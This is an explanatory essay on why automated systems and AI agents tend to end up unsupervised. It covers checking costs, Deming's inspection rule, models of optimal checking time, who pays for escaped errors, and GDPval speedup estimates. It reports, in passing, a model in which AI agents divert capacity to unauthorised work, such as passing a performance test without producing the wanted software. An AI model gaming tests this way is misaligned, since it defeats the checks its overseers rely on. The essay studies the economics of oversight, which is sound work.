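# Why automated systems tend to run unsupervised

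## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

To supervise an automated system, a person watches or checks its work and has the power to correct it. Governments, consultancies and software companies commonly recommend supervision as a safeguard against machine error (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). But supervision takes time, and people automate a task largely to save time.

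Suppose a clerk at an insurance office needs ten minutes to decide a claim, and a program needs one second. To check the program's decision carefully, the clerk must open the file, read the policy and the bills, and work out what the insurer owes, which takes nine minutes. Checking 1,000 claims this way takes 150 hours, compared with about 167 for deciding them without the program. This saves a tenth of the labour, before the office pays for the software or for redoing wrong decisions. If the clerk instead glances at each decision for thirty seconds, the 1,000 claims take a little over eight hours, which saves nearly all the labour but leaves the office dependent on the program being right.

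The argument that automated systems tend to run unsupervised generalises from cases like this one:

1. The gain from automating a task is the human effort saved.
2. For some tasks, a real check of the machine's output costs nearly as much effort as the task itself.
3. For those tasks, full supervision removes most or all of the gain.
4. Owners therefore reduce supervision.
5. Errors that only supervision would catch go unnoticed.

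The argument does not assume that anyone is careless or that the machine errs often. An owner who counts every cost correctly may still arrive at step 4. The argument covers only the tasks that step 2 picks out. Owners can reduce supervision openly by dropping the check, or they can keep a person in place but cut the time per case until that person approves decisions without being able to judge them. The second arrangement, nominal review, looks the same as real review on an organisation chart.

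### Four forms of supervision

A person can supervise a machine in several ways, and the prices differ widely.

The most demanding form of supervision is approval before each action, where the machine proposes an action and waits until a person agrees. If the person really checks, this can stop an error before it does any harm, but every action takes the full checking time, plus the time the machine stands idle. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through many actions of their own, such as running commands or editing files, request this approval through on-screen prompts. The time approval takes depends on what the person does before giving it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists the steps of a proper check on a program change: read every changed branch of the code, reconstruct the intended behaviour, run the relevant tests and compare the result with the task.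 This is far more work than clicking "approve", but approval without these checks leaves much the same record.

Under the second form, a person watches the machine while it works and can interrupt it, like an operator in a control room or a safety driver in a self-driving car. The machine no longer waits for the person, but someone must be paid for every hour it runs, however few errors it makes. One watcher per machine means a full wage per machine, so the arrangement saves money only if one person can watch several machines at once. The watcher also has to stay attentive through long stretches when nothing happens.

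Inspecting a sample afterwards takes much less time. A careful check of 5% of the office's 1,000 claims takes seven and a half hours. But the sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Even if all fifty checks find no errors, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. The office also corrects only the errors in the sample. By then the insurer has paid or refused the claims, so the method suits reversible decisions.

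Last, the owner can wait for complaints. The owner has almost nothing to do until one arrives, because the people affected find the errors. They can report an error only if they know about the decision, can tell that it is wrong and have somewhere to complain. A claimant who received too much money has little reason to complain.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that step-by-step oversight of agents is expensive, and that reducing it moves the work of verification elsewhere. Somebody still has to set the agent's authority beforehand, keep evidence while it runs, validate the result, and handle any dispute. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents on agents to see which of these arrangements were clearly described. The agent's access to tools was clear in 40 of them and the monitoring records in 37. Far fewer were clear about the points where supervision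 would have to happen: 6 made clear where the agent stops for a check, 4 whether whoever validates the work is independent of the agent, 2 how to recover from a wrong action, and 1 how an affected person could challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail, and companies may run controls that they never describe in public.

### Where the argument comes from

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is an early statement of the difficulty. It deals with process plants and, in passing, with aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, including monitoring the machine. Bainbridge saw a serious irony in installing automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asking the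 operator to make sure that it is working.

The person monitoring therefore faces two difficulties. The first is knowing what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays in a batch process, where temperatures and pressures must follow a set path over time. The second is harder to solve with training. A computer applying fully specified rules decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so no person can confirm in real time that it is following the rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and has no sound basis for judging them if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task".

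Bainbridge also reported a 1980 finding by Ephrath that is close to step 3. Performance was worse with computer assistance than without it, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Ephrath presented the study as a talk and Bainbridge gives no figures, so the finding is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

The 1983 paper is mostly about what a person can do, and only incidentally about the cost of supervision. Its sentence on the irony describes a machine that does the job "better". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point with a machine that does the job "more reliably, or cheaper", and the word "cheaper" introduces the economic argument. Mitchell and colleagues take a different point from Bainbridge, that operators lose skill when they no longer do the work, and apply it to people who oversee AI agents.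 This reason to doubt supervision is separate from the economic one and would hold even if supervision were free.

Austin Clyde's *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (2021) makes the economic version of the argument. The article responds to the right in European data-protection law to obtain human intervention in an automated decision. Clyde argued that if an organisation had enough reviewers to examine every decision and justify it as their own, it would not need the automation, since those reviewers could have made the decisions themselves. Clyde expected technology companies instead to minimise reviewers' power wherever they could. The article's evidence is slight and comes mainly from content moderation on social networks, where software selects the posts that moderators see and the moderators are under pressure to work faster. Clyde's standard for review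 is also severe, because a reviewer who could defend each decision as their own has more or less made it again. Many useful checks require less than that; for example, a clerk can notice that the office has paid the same claim twice without forming any view of its merits.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, present the dilemma to police forces that are considering general-purpose language models for summarising intelligence and drafting reports. To find an error in such a summary, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. They argue that the model's contribution is redundant in the first case and that the reviewer repeats the model's work in the second. They exempt narrow tools, such as a risk score with a known error rate, because an officer who uses one adds information that the tool lacks and has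 no need to recheck its calculation. The exemption is sensible and limits the reach of step 2. However, the first half of the dilemma is too strong, because a summary can save writing time even when the reviewer already knows what it should say. An officer who sat through an interview may see within a minute that a summary of it has the wrong date, when writing that summary could have taken an hour.

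### What automation buys besides saved labour

Step 1 assumes that saved effort is the only gain from automation, but many buyers have wanted something else. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Motivation for artificial intelligence technology adoption and utilization* reports the reasons given by US companies that used AI between 2016 and 2018: 49.4% wanted better quality or reliability of their processes, 27.6% wanted to automate labour, and 23.9% wanted a wider range of goods or services. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau’s 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025) reports that improving the quality and reliability of processes was again the most common reason for using AI between 2020 and 2022, at 45.8%. Businesses that adopted AI in those years most often reported no overall change in their number of workers. For robots,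 the most common reason was automating human tasks, at 50.8%, although its lead over the quality motives was not statistically significant.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners with deployed AI agents why they had built them. Of these, 80% named higher productivity, 72% named fewer hours of human work, and 12% named lower risk. The comparison with the government surveys is loose, because the respondents came largely through the researchers' own networks and events and answered a differently worded question. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that step 1 describes agents better than it describes the AI software of a few years earlier.

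A fully supervised system may still be worth buying if the buyer wants something other than labour savings, depending on the benefit. Supervision need not reduce accuracy. If the program and the clerk tend to make different mistakes, the two together may settle fewer claims wrongly than the clerk alone, and an insurer could be willing to pay for 150 hours of checking to get that result. Safety benefits also remain under supervision, since a machine that works inside a radioactive chamber is useful even if an operator watches it constantly from outside. Speed is harder to preserve. A program that decides in a second and then waits nine minutes for approval takes nine minutes and one second, so it stays fast only if the form of supervision lets it continue without waiting. Supervision can also limit scale, because the output of a system that needs approval for everything cannot grow faster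 than the reviewers' hours.

When an automated system is used to widen access, its benefit is largest where the owner is least able to supervise it. For example, an office where nobody reads Portuguese can use translation software to accept claims in Portuguese. This may be worth a great deal to the claimants, but nobody in the office can check the translation.

### Claims that evidence could overturn

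Each of the later steps is an empirical claim that could be false for a given task. Step 2 depends on measured checking times, which vary by type of work. The subtraction in step 3 assumes that a minute of checking costs the same as a minute of doing the work. If only a senior adjuster can spot the program's mistakes, nine minutes of checking may cost the office more than ten minutes of a clerk's time.

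Writers on software engineering already treat step 3 as a practical risk. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a synthesis of work on AI-assisted programming, concludes that net productivity can fall when the extra effort of reviewing and integrating the output exceeds the time saved in producing it. It describes this relationship qualitatively, without a measured threshold, and reports that measurable gains are possible where teams choose their tasks carefully and use the tools with discipline. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that excessive oversight reduces the efficiency gained by delegating work to agents. It recommends review where human judgement materially affects the safety or usefulness of the outcome, and letting routine work proceed without it.

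*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the fullest account of why owners would go further than that, but the account is theoretical. In its model, a firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the human wage, but can afford to verify the output only when verification costs less than a budget set by the value of the task or of its safety. The cost of verification is *wt*/*S*, where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* the time until the outcome shows whether the decision was right, and *S* the expert's accumulated experience. Experience speeds up the check but also raises the wage, so a more experienced expert may be no cheaper. Because *t* includes the wait for the outcome, a decision whose results take years to appear looks prohibitively expensive to verify, even if the review itself takes an afternoon. When a task in the model is cheap enough to automate but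 too expensive to verify, the firm deploys the machine anyway, because it keeps the gain while other people bear part of the damage. Data would be needed to show whether real firms behave this way.

Some evidence counts against this argument. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate them. Teams were deliberately giving up capability to keep control. But the answers date from 2025, when reliability was the builders' main difficulty, and an owner has good reason to supervise a machine that fails often. Step 4 concerns what happens once failures are rare enough that checking seems wasteful. Automation could also make more supervision possible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that researchers who hand over routine coding could spend the time they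 gain on oversight, that AI systems leave fuller records than human workers do, and that automated tools could reduce the effort of checking. These are only possibilities, and owners could put the researchers' freed time to other uses.

Supervision may also fade for a good reason. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, observes that nobody expects an accountant to verify a pocket calculator's sums by hand. Once a tax program outperforms human specialists, Fagan argues, company directors could meet their duty by making sure it continues to outperform them, without having people verify its work. On this view, step 4 happens but step 5 does little harm, because there are few errors to miss. That conclusion is safe only if somebody has measured the program's error rate against the specialists'. A lack of reported errors is not enough, since an unsupervised program can make many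 mistakes that nobody reports.

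## How much checking is worth paying for?

An owner deciding how much to check needs to know how long a check takes, how often the system is wrong, and what an escaped error costs. An escaped error is one that no check catches before the output is used. Simple arithmetic with these quantities shows when a careful owner would check every output or none, and how the answer changes when somebody else pays for the mistakes.

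### The ceiling on speed

Suppose a task takes *H* minutes by hand. With an automated system, a person spends *P* minutes giving instructions, *L* minutes waiting and *V* minutes checking. Even if the output is always right, the assisted task takes *P* + *L* + *V* minutes, so the speedup is at most *H*/(*P* + *L* + *V*). In the insurance office described earlier, a claim takes ten minutes to decide by hand and nine minutes to check, so the speedup cannot exceed about 1.1. Cutting the check to thirty seconds would raise this limit to about 19, but a more accurate or faster program would not raise it.

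*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) starts its model of checking from this ceiling. The ceiling is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the part of a job a faster machine cannot speed up limits the speedup of the whole job. That limit can be far below the speedup on the machine's own part. OpenAI announced in 2025 that frontier models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark roughly 100 times faster than experts, but Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, GPT-5 can make that work at most 3.6 times faster.

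The ceiling also assumes that the first output is usable. *The Futzing Fraction* (Glyph, 2025) includes the time spent on repeated attempts. In its example, a task takes 45 minutes by hand, and each attempt with a language model takes five minutes to write the prompt, one to run and five to check. If half the attempts succeed, the person needs two on average and spends about 49% of the manual time. If one in four succeeds, the figure is 98%, and at one in five the person would have finished sooner without the model. Glyph chose these numbers to favour the model. The formula assumes that the person recognises every failed attempt, so it doesn't account for errors they miss.

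The limit remains even when checking becomes trivial. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that in any project with new elements, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the project, because a person must still specify each new element. Easier checking only reduces the effort per unit of work.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

The ceiling takes the checking time as given, so an owner cannot use it to decide how much to check. Factories faced that question long before AI, when they had to decide whether to inspect parts from suppliers. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule in his book *Out of the Crisis*, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it with his examples. The rule uses the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. If the fraction of bad parts is above this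 ratio, the factory inspects every part; if it is below, the factory inspects none.

Inspecting half the parts is never the cheapest choice. Nothing distinguishes the parts beforehand, so each inspection costs the same and saves the same repair cost on average. If inspecting one part saves money, inspecting the next one does too.

One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that paid $0.30 to test an integrated circuit and $30 to dismantle and repair a set with a bad one. The break-even error rate, below which checking costs more than the errors it would catch, was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, yet the company tested them all. With 60 circuits in each set, this wasted nearly $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. Since 0.1% of transactions were wrong, it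 was cheaper to check them all.

The same division works for the insurance office. If a check takes nine minutes and an error that gets through takes 600 minutes to fix, the break-even error rate is 1.5%. The office should check every claim if the program is wrong on 2% of them, and none if it is wrong on 1%.

Deming's rule depends on conditions that an office may not meet. In the factory, workers test every finished product before it leaves, so a bad part that nobody inspected is still found, though the product then needs repair. An insurance decision usually has no final test. The rule also needs a stable error rate. SPC for Excel warns that a company which stops inspecting must still sample enough parts to know that its supplier's defects vary only at random around a steady level. Papadakis, who supervised quality systems and inspection in manufacturing, compared the rule with several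 factory cases in 1985 and found that practice followed it. Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until full inspection became unnecessary, but in several of these cases that had not happened over a long period, and the factories still had to inspect everything.

### How long to look

Deming's inspector either tests a part or leaves it alone. A person reading a report can stop after one minute or after forty, and the longer they read, the more likely they are to find a mistake. Lijo's model covers this situation. The system produces a draft that contains an error with probability *q*. If an error is present, the person needs *k* minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

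1 − exp(−*V*/*k*).

With *k* = 5, five minutes of checking catches 63% of errors, ten minutes catches 86%, and fifteen minutes catches 95%. The formula comes from B. O. Koopman's work on search for the US Navy in the 1940s. It describes a person who searches steadily and has no better idea where the error is in the tenth minute than in the first.

An error that the person finds costs *R* minutes to repair. One that escapes costs *c* minutes later on, and *c* is larger than *R*. The person picks the checking time that makes the expected total as small as possible. Instructing and waiting take the same time whatever they pick, so the part that matters is

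*V* + *q* × (chance of finding the error × *R* + chance of missing it × *c*).

Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. At the start, a minute of checking saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k*: the draft has an error with probability *q*, the person finds it at a rate of 1/*k* per minute, and finding it replaces a cost of *c* with a cost of *R*. The saving then shrinks in proportion to exp(−*V*/*k*), because it becomes less and less likely that an error is still there to be found. If even the first moment of checking saves less than it costs, the person should not check at all. This happens when *q* is below the break-even error rate

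*q*∗ = *k*/(*c* − *R*).

Above that rate, the person should stop when another minute of checking saves only one minute, which happens after *k* ln(*q*/*q*∗) minutes.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it escapes (*k* = 5, *R* = 10, *c* = 600). The break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, the first minute of checking saves nearly twelve minutes, and the person should check for about 12 minutes. The check, the repairs and the remaining escaped errors then take about 18 minutes per draft, compared with 60 without a check.

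Now suppose the owner bears only 60 of the 600 minutes, and customers or the public bear the rest. For the owner, *c* is 60, so the break-even error rate rises to 5/50, or 10%. The owner's best checking time for the same system falls from 12 minutes to zero, although an escaped error does as much harm as before.

| System's error rate | Checking time if the owner bears all 600 minutes | Escaped errors | Checking time if the owner bears 60 minutes | Escaped errors |
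|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 0 min | 1% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% | 0 min | 3% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0 min | 10% |
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 5.5 min | 10% |

### Better systems, misplaced trust and clean audits

In the table, an owner who bears the full cost lets through an error in 0.85% of drafts, whether the system is wrong 30% of the time or 1%. As long as the system's error rate is above break-even, the person checking always stops when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to the same level, and a better system only gets them there sooner. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate within that range saves about 2.3*k* minutes of checking, which is 11.5 minutes here. The share of drafts with an escaped error falls only when the system's error rate drops below break-even, where checking is no longer worthwhile.

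Easier checking leaves fewer errors in the work. If errors took half as long to find, the break-even rate in the example would fall to 0.42%, and the best checking time for the system with a 10% error rate would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. Near the break-even rate, easier checking increases the time spent, because people check drafts that they would otherwise have let through.

These results assume that the person knows the error rate. Suppose they believe it is 1% when it is 10%. They check for less than a minute and finish about 12 minutes sooner, counting the repairs they no longer make. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with an error, ten times as many as before, and the total loss per draft rises by 33.5 minutes. A manager who measured only working time would think this employee was more productive. Someone who makes the opposite mistake and expects an error in every draft checks for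 too long, but loses only about seven minutes.

There is some evidence of this pattern in people, but it is ambiguous. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them were right. Those who had the model and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. Lijo calculates that using the model saved time overall only if somebody could later catch and undo a wrong answer with less than about 47 minutes' work. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have judged correctly that a wrong answer in an experiment would matter little to them. Lijo notes that the published data cannot separate these explanations.

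An owner who wants to stop checking therefore needs evidence that the error rate is below break-even. If the true rate were exactly *q*∗, the chance of finding no errors in *n* drafts would be (1 − *q*∗)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/*q*∗ drafts. In the example, the owner would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. At 15 minutes each, long enough to catch 95% of errors in this model, the audits would take 88 hours. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, low enough that nobody should be checking it, has only about a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. The result also holds only for the kind of task that the owner audited, so many owners who stop checking will probably do so without this evidence.

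### Which results survive a test

Lijo's exact formulas assume steady search. Real errors may get harder to spot as checking goes on, or the reader may need time to understand the document before finding any. Lijo tried one detection curve of each kind. Checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors changed as the system improved. The result on over-trust held up better. In 11 of 12 comparisons, over-trust made the work faster and let more errors through, and in the other it made the work neither slower nor more accurate. Lijo also proves that over-trust never makes the work slower or more accurate under any detection curve, because a person who expects fewer errors never has a reason to check for longer. The ceiling on speed does not depend on the curve.

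Another assumption is that people decide in advance how long to check and then read the whole draft. If they instead stop at the first error they find, slightly more errors get through when the system is more accurate. The rate is 0.84% for a system that is wrong 2% of the time, 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%, rather than a constant 0.85%.

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It reviewed short briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the underlying figures one line at a time. Its instructions were to count each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours lost, so a full check of nine lookups was worth the 27 minutes if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

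When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it checked either none of the brief or all of it, which took nine lookups. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% and above it always checked the whole brief. This is closer to Deming's rule than to the gradual increase in Lijo's model, even though a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three caught 48%.

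Lijo then planted errors in 30% of the briefs and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. By the time values in the instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to the errors it missed. It corrected the figure every time it saw a line that exposed the error, so errors got through only when it didn't look up such a line. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated track record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

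The experiment is a fair test of how a reviewer responds to a stated error rate, but a weak test of the model as a description of people. The costs were in the reviewer's instructions, so it could do the sum directly, and an employee usually has no such figures. Nor could the experiment test the claim that a better system makes work no cleaner. Nine lookups covered every line, so nothing escaped from a full check, whereas the model assumes a search that never quite ends. (Whether AI systems can take over checking from people is a separate question.)

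### When other people pay for the error

Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, mentions a company that "reduced" its defects by removing eight of its ten inspectors. This appeared to work until customers returned the defective goods and filed claims. Having to pay for the defects it had missed gave the company a reason to inspect again. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may never have to pay for its error.

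In the example where the owner bears 60 of the 600 minutes, dropping the check saves the owner about 8 minutes per draft and loses everyone else about 49. The owner also needs less evidence to justify dropping it. With a break-even rate of 10%, 29 clean audits are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 352 for an owner who bears all 600 minutes. Every number in the owner's calculation can be correct, so an outside reviewer who looked only at the owner's accounts would find nothing wrong.

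Burdens can be divided similarly between an employee and an employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. The worker has an accurate view of the system and no bias towards trusting it. In the paper's illustrative example, getting the task right instead of wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%.

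Suppose a worker in this model cannot spot the system's errors and the task takes one unit of effort. Delegating the task would save that unit but lose the worker 1.4 units through extra failures, so the worker does it by hand. If the system improves to 70%, the expected loss drops to 0.7 units and the worker delegates every task. The employer is now worse off by one unit per task, even though the system has improved and the worker has made no mistake. The change is sudden because the worker's gain from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so if delegating one task benefits the worker, delegating them all benefits the worker most. Workers who are good at spotting errors become more valuable to the employer when they have the system. Huang and colleagues' result therefore depends on who is checking as well as on who pays.

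In theory, a fine can make the two calculations give the same answer. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a person chooses the socially best amount of checking if the expected fine for an escaped error equals the damage it does to others. In the running example that damage is 540 minutes, so if an auditor finds one escaped error in ten, the fine must be worth 5,400 minutes, or 90 hours of work. The proof assumes that the authority can collect the fine, that the chance of an audit is fixed and that the person cares only about the average outcome. The first assumption fails for a small firm that would go bankrupt before paying. The authority also has to know the damage, which none of these models estimates; Lijo, for example, leaves *c* for the owner to fill in.

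### Cheap automation and slow verification

Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of verification, using the formula given earlier, with the cost of automation. They calculate a task's cost to automate by dividing its complexity by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge. Doubling computing power therefore halves the cost of automation, but it does not directly lower the cost of verification.

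The two curves sort tasks into four groups. Some tasks are cheap to automate and affordable to verify, some are affordable to verify but too expensive to automate, and some are too expensive to automate or verify. The fourth group causes the problems, because its tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. As computing power grows, tasks that people used to do by hand become cheap to automate, and those that are expensive to verify join this group. Catalini and colleagues suggest that chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code spread first because users can judge their output in seconds.

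Verification may become more expensive, because automation removes the practice that gives people experience. In the model, if hands-on work halves and no training replaces it, experience eventually halves too, and the cost of verification doubles at a given wage. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the model, says that biology fixes the time a person needs to check AI output. This claim is stronger than the model, in which training and better monitoring both reduce the cost.

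Lijo's arithmetic shows how a firm could deploy a system without verification, as Catalini and colleagues expect. Suppose a task takes 15 minutes by hand, the system is wrong 10% of the time, and instructing it and waiting take no time. An owner who bears all 600 minutes lost to an uncaught error would not automate, because even with the best amount of checking the owner would lose an average of 18 minutes per draft. An owner who bears only 60 of those minutes expects to lose six per unchecked draft, so this owner automates and does not check. The total expected loss to everyone is then 60 minutes per draft, for a task a person could have done in 15.

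In Catalini and colleagues' model, however, this behaviour is closer to an assumption than a result. Firms deploy a system whenever it costs less than the human wage, however many errors they expect. The error rate affects neither the cost of verification nor the budget for it, so the model cannot represent the harmless case in which a firm stops checking because the system is almost always right. The wage and the verification budget are fixed inputs in the core model. Catalini and colleagues expect legal liability to raise the budget but do not estimate by how much.

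### Do owners spend too little on verification?

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that when wages can change, owners who ignore part of the harm do not always spend too little on verification. In Pinter's model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without producing the software the firm wanted. Diversion reduces the firm's income and raises the risk of a loss common to all firms. No single firm takes its own effect on that risk into account.

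Firms in the model can pay for verification, which makes diversion less attractive to the agents. A firm that alone increases verification gets more useful work and pays the same wages. When every firm increases it, production expands, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages make the agents' useful work less profitable, which weakens their incentive to do it and undoes part of the benefit. Each owner therefore overestimates the return on verification. Without the common risk, people would be slightly better off if all firms cut verification a little. When that risk is present, more verification also makes the shared loss less likely, which may or may not outweigh the wage effect.

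Pinter gets a clearer result when the money for verification comes out of spending on AI capacity. If firms shift a little of their spending this way, useful output stays about the same while diversion and the risk of a common loss both fall, so people are better off. On this account, the problem is how firms divide their spending between buying more AI and controlling the AI they already have.

The finding does not transfer directly to the clerk with a pile of claims. Verification in Pinter's model works like a hidden test that discourages an agent from cheating, whereas the clerk is searching for honest mistakes, which does not change the program's incentives. The wage effect also needs many firms to act together, so it gives an individual insurer no reason to check less. The model also does not establish how large these effects are in practice. Pinter took the main parameters from twelve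 assessments by four language models, whose central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity. Pinter suggests estimating the model from data on how much capacity agents actually divert as a possible next step.

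## When does checking take as long as doing?

The clerk in the insurance office needed nine minutes to check a decision that took ten minutes to make. In real work, checking can take almost no time compared with the task, or it can take longer than the task if the checker has to redo it and also read the machine's version. The difference depends mainly on how much of the original work the checker has to repeat.

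Suppose a task takes *G* minutes of finding and reading material, *J* minutes of judgement and *W* minutes of writing. The checker reads the finished output in *r* minutes, then repeats a share *a* of the gathering and a share *b* of the judgement. The ratio of checking to doing is

(*aG* + *bJ* + *r*)/(*G* + *J* + *W*).

A machine that writes well saves the checker nearly all of *W*. Whether it also saves them the reading and thinking depends on the kind of answer it gives.

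### What the checker has to repeat

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If a program splits 8,051 into 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms it, but finding those factors by hand, trying each prime in turn, would take 23 divisions. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. Recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. A student can also check a proposed solution to a differential equation by substituting it back in. Some optimisation methods produce a certificate, which is extra output proving that no better solution exists, so a phone may be able to confirm what a powerful computer found. Cook accepts an unreliable AI system for problems like these because wrong answers are easy to reject.

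Some of a program's answers can be harder to check than others. A hospital manager can see whether a proposed roster covers every shift. If the program reports that no roster will work, the manager has no roster to inspect. Some negative answers have certificates, which are proofs that can be checked, but without one the manager would have to repeat the search.

A figure in a business report has no built-in test, so the checker must reopen its source. Lijo imagines a one-page brief with nine figures from three companies' filings, which takes ninety minutes to prepare by hand. One analyst compares an AI draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. Another reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The first analyst spends the extra 28 minutes finding the figures in the filings and correcting the wrong ones, or about three minutes per figure. The 34 minutes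 are still only 38% of the manual time, because the analyst did not have to decide what to include or write the text. That share would fall if the draft gave a page number for every figure, and rise if the brief had more figures in it. However, checking the figures in the draft does not reveal missing ones. To find those, the analyst has to read the filings as if writing the brief.

Other answers can be checked only by making the judgement again. Suppose a benefits official takes an hour to decide a disability claim: 35 minutes to read the medical reports and the claimant's own account, 15 to weigh them against the rules, and ten to write the letter. A program now produces the decision and the letter. The official can read the letter in two minutes, but to know whether the decision is right, they still have to read the evidence and weigh it against the rules. The check takes 52 minutes, or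 87% of the original hour. Reasons in the letter help a little, since the official can look up the reports it mentions, but they don't help with a report that the program ignored.

Diagnosis and treatment decisions have the same difficulty. Lijo summarises a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with AI assistance took 119 seconds longer per case than those without it, and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. The extra time includes asking the system questions and reading its replies as well as checking them.

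### Professional tasks in GDPval

The broadest measurement of the ratio of checking time to doing time comes from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which draws on the work of 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated both times for 220 tasks. Experienced professionals reported how long each task took, and other experts in the same occupation corrected the times, which averaged 404 minutes. Graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they judged work on a task, as recorded by software. Checking therefore took 27% as long as doing the task.

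Grading is only a rough stand-in for checking. The graders compared two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which may take longer than examining one. But they only had to decide which was better, whereas an employee responsible for a document has to find its mistakes. The time spent grading also didn't make the judgments certain, since human graders agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons.

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to produce a draft. Adding the 109 minutes of review gives 113.5 minutes, and 404/113.5 is the maximum speedup of 3.6 mentioned earlier. To estimate the speedup with real drafts, Patwardhan and colleagues counted a draft as acceptable only if graders preferred it to the expert's own work, which happened 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the whole task whenever a draft fails, the average time is

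4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is a speedup of 1.12. An expert who keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one passes needs 113.5/0.39, or about 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39. The older models did worse.

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speedup without review | Speedup with one try | Speedup with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
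| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

An expert who tries the machine once on each task spends time waiting and checking every time, but saves the time of doing the task only when the draft is acceptable. The machine therefore saves time overall only if the share of acceptable drafts is larger than the ratio of waiting and checking time to doing time. In GDPval that threshold is about 28%. o4-mini barely passed it, and GPT-4o fell well short, so using it would have slowed the experts down. In the insurance office, where checking a claim takes nine minutes and processing it by hand takes ten, the program has to be right on more than 90% of claims before the clerk saves any time.

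The figure of 1.12 is probably too low for GPT-5, because experts could often repair a weak draft more quickly than they could start again. When other experts reviewed a sample of its losing drafts, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human version, and they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft, and it leaves out the harm a catastrophic mistake would do.

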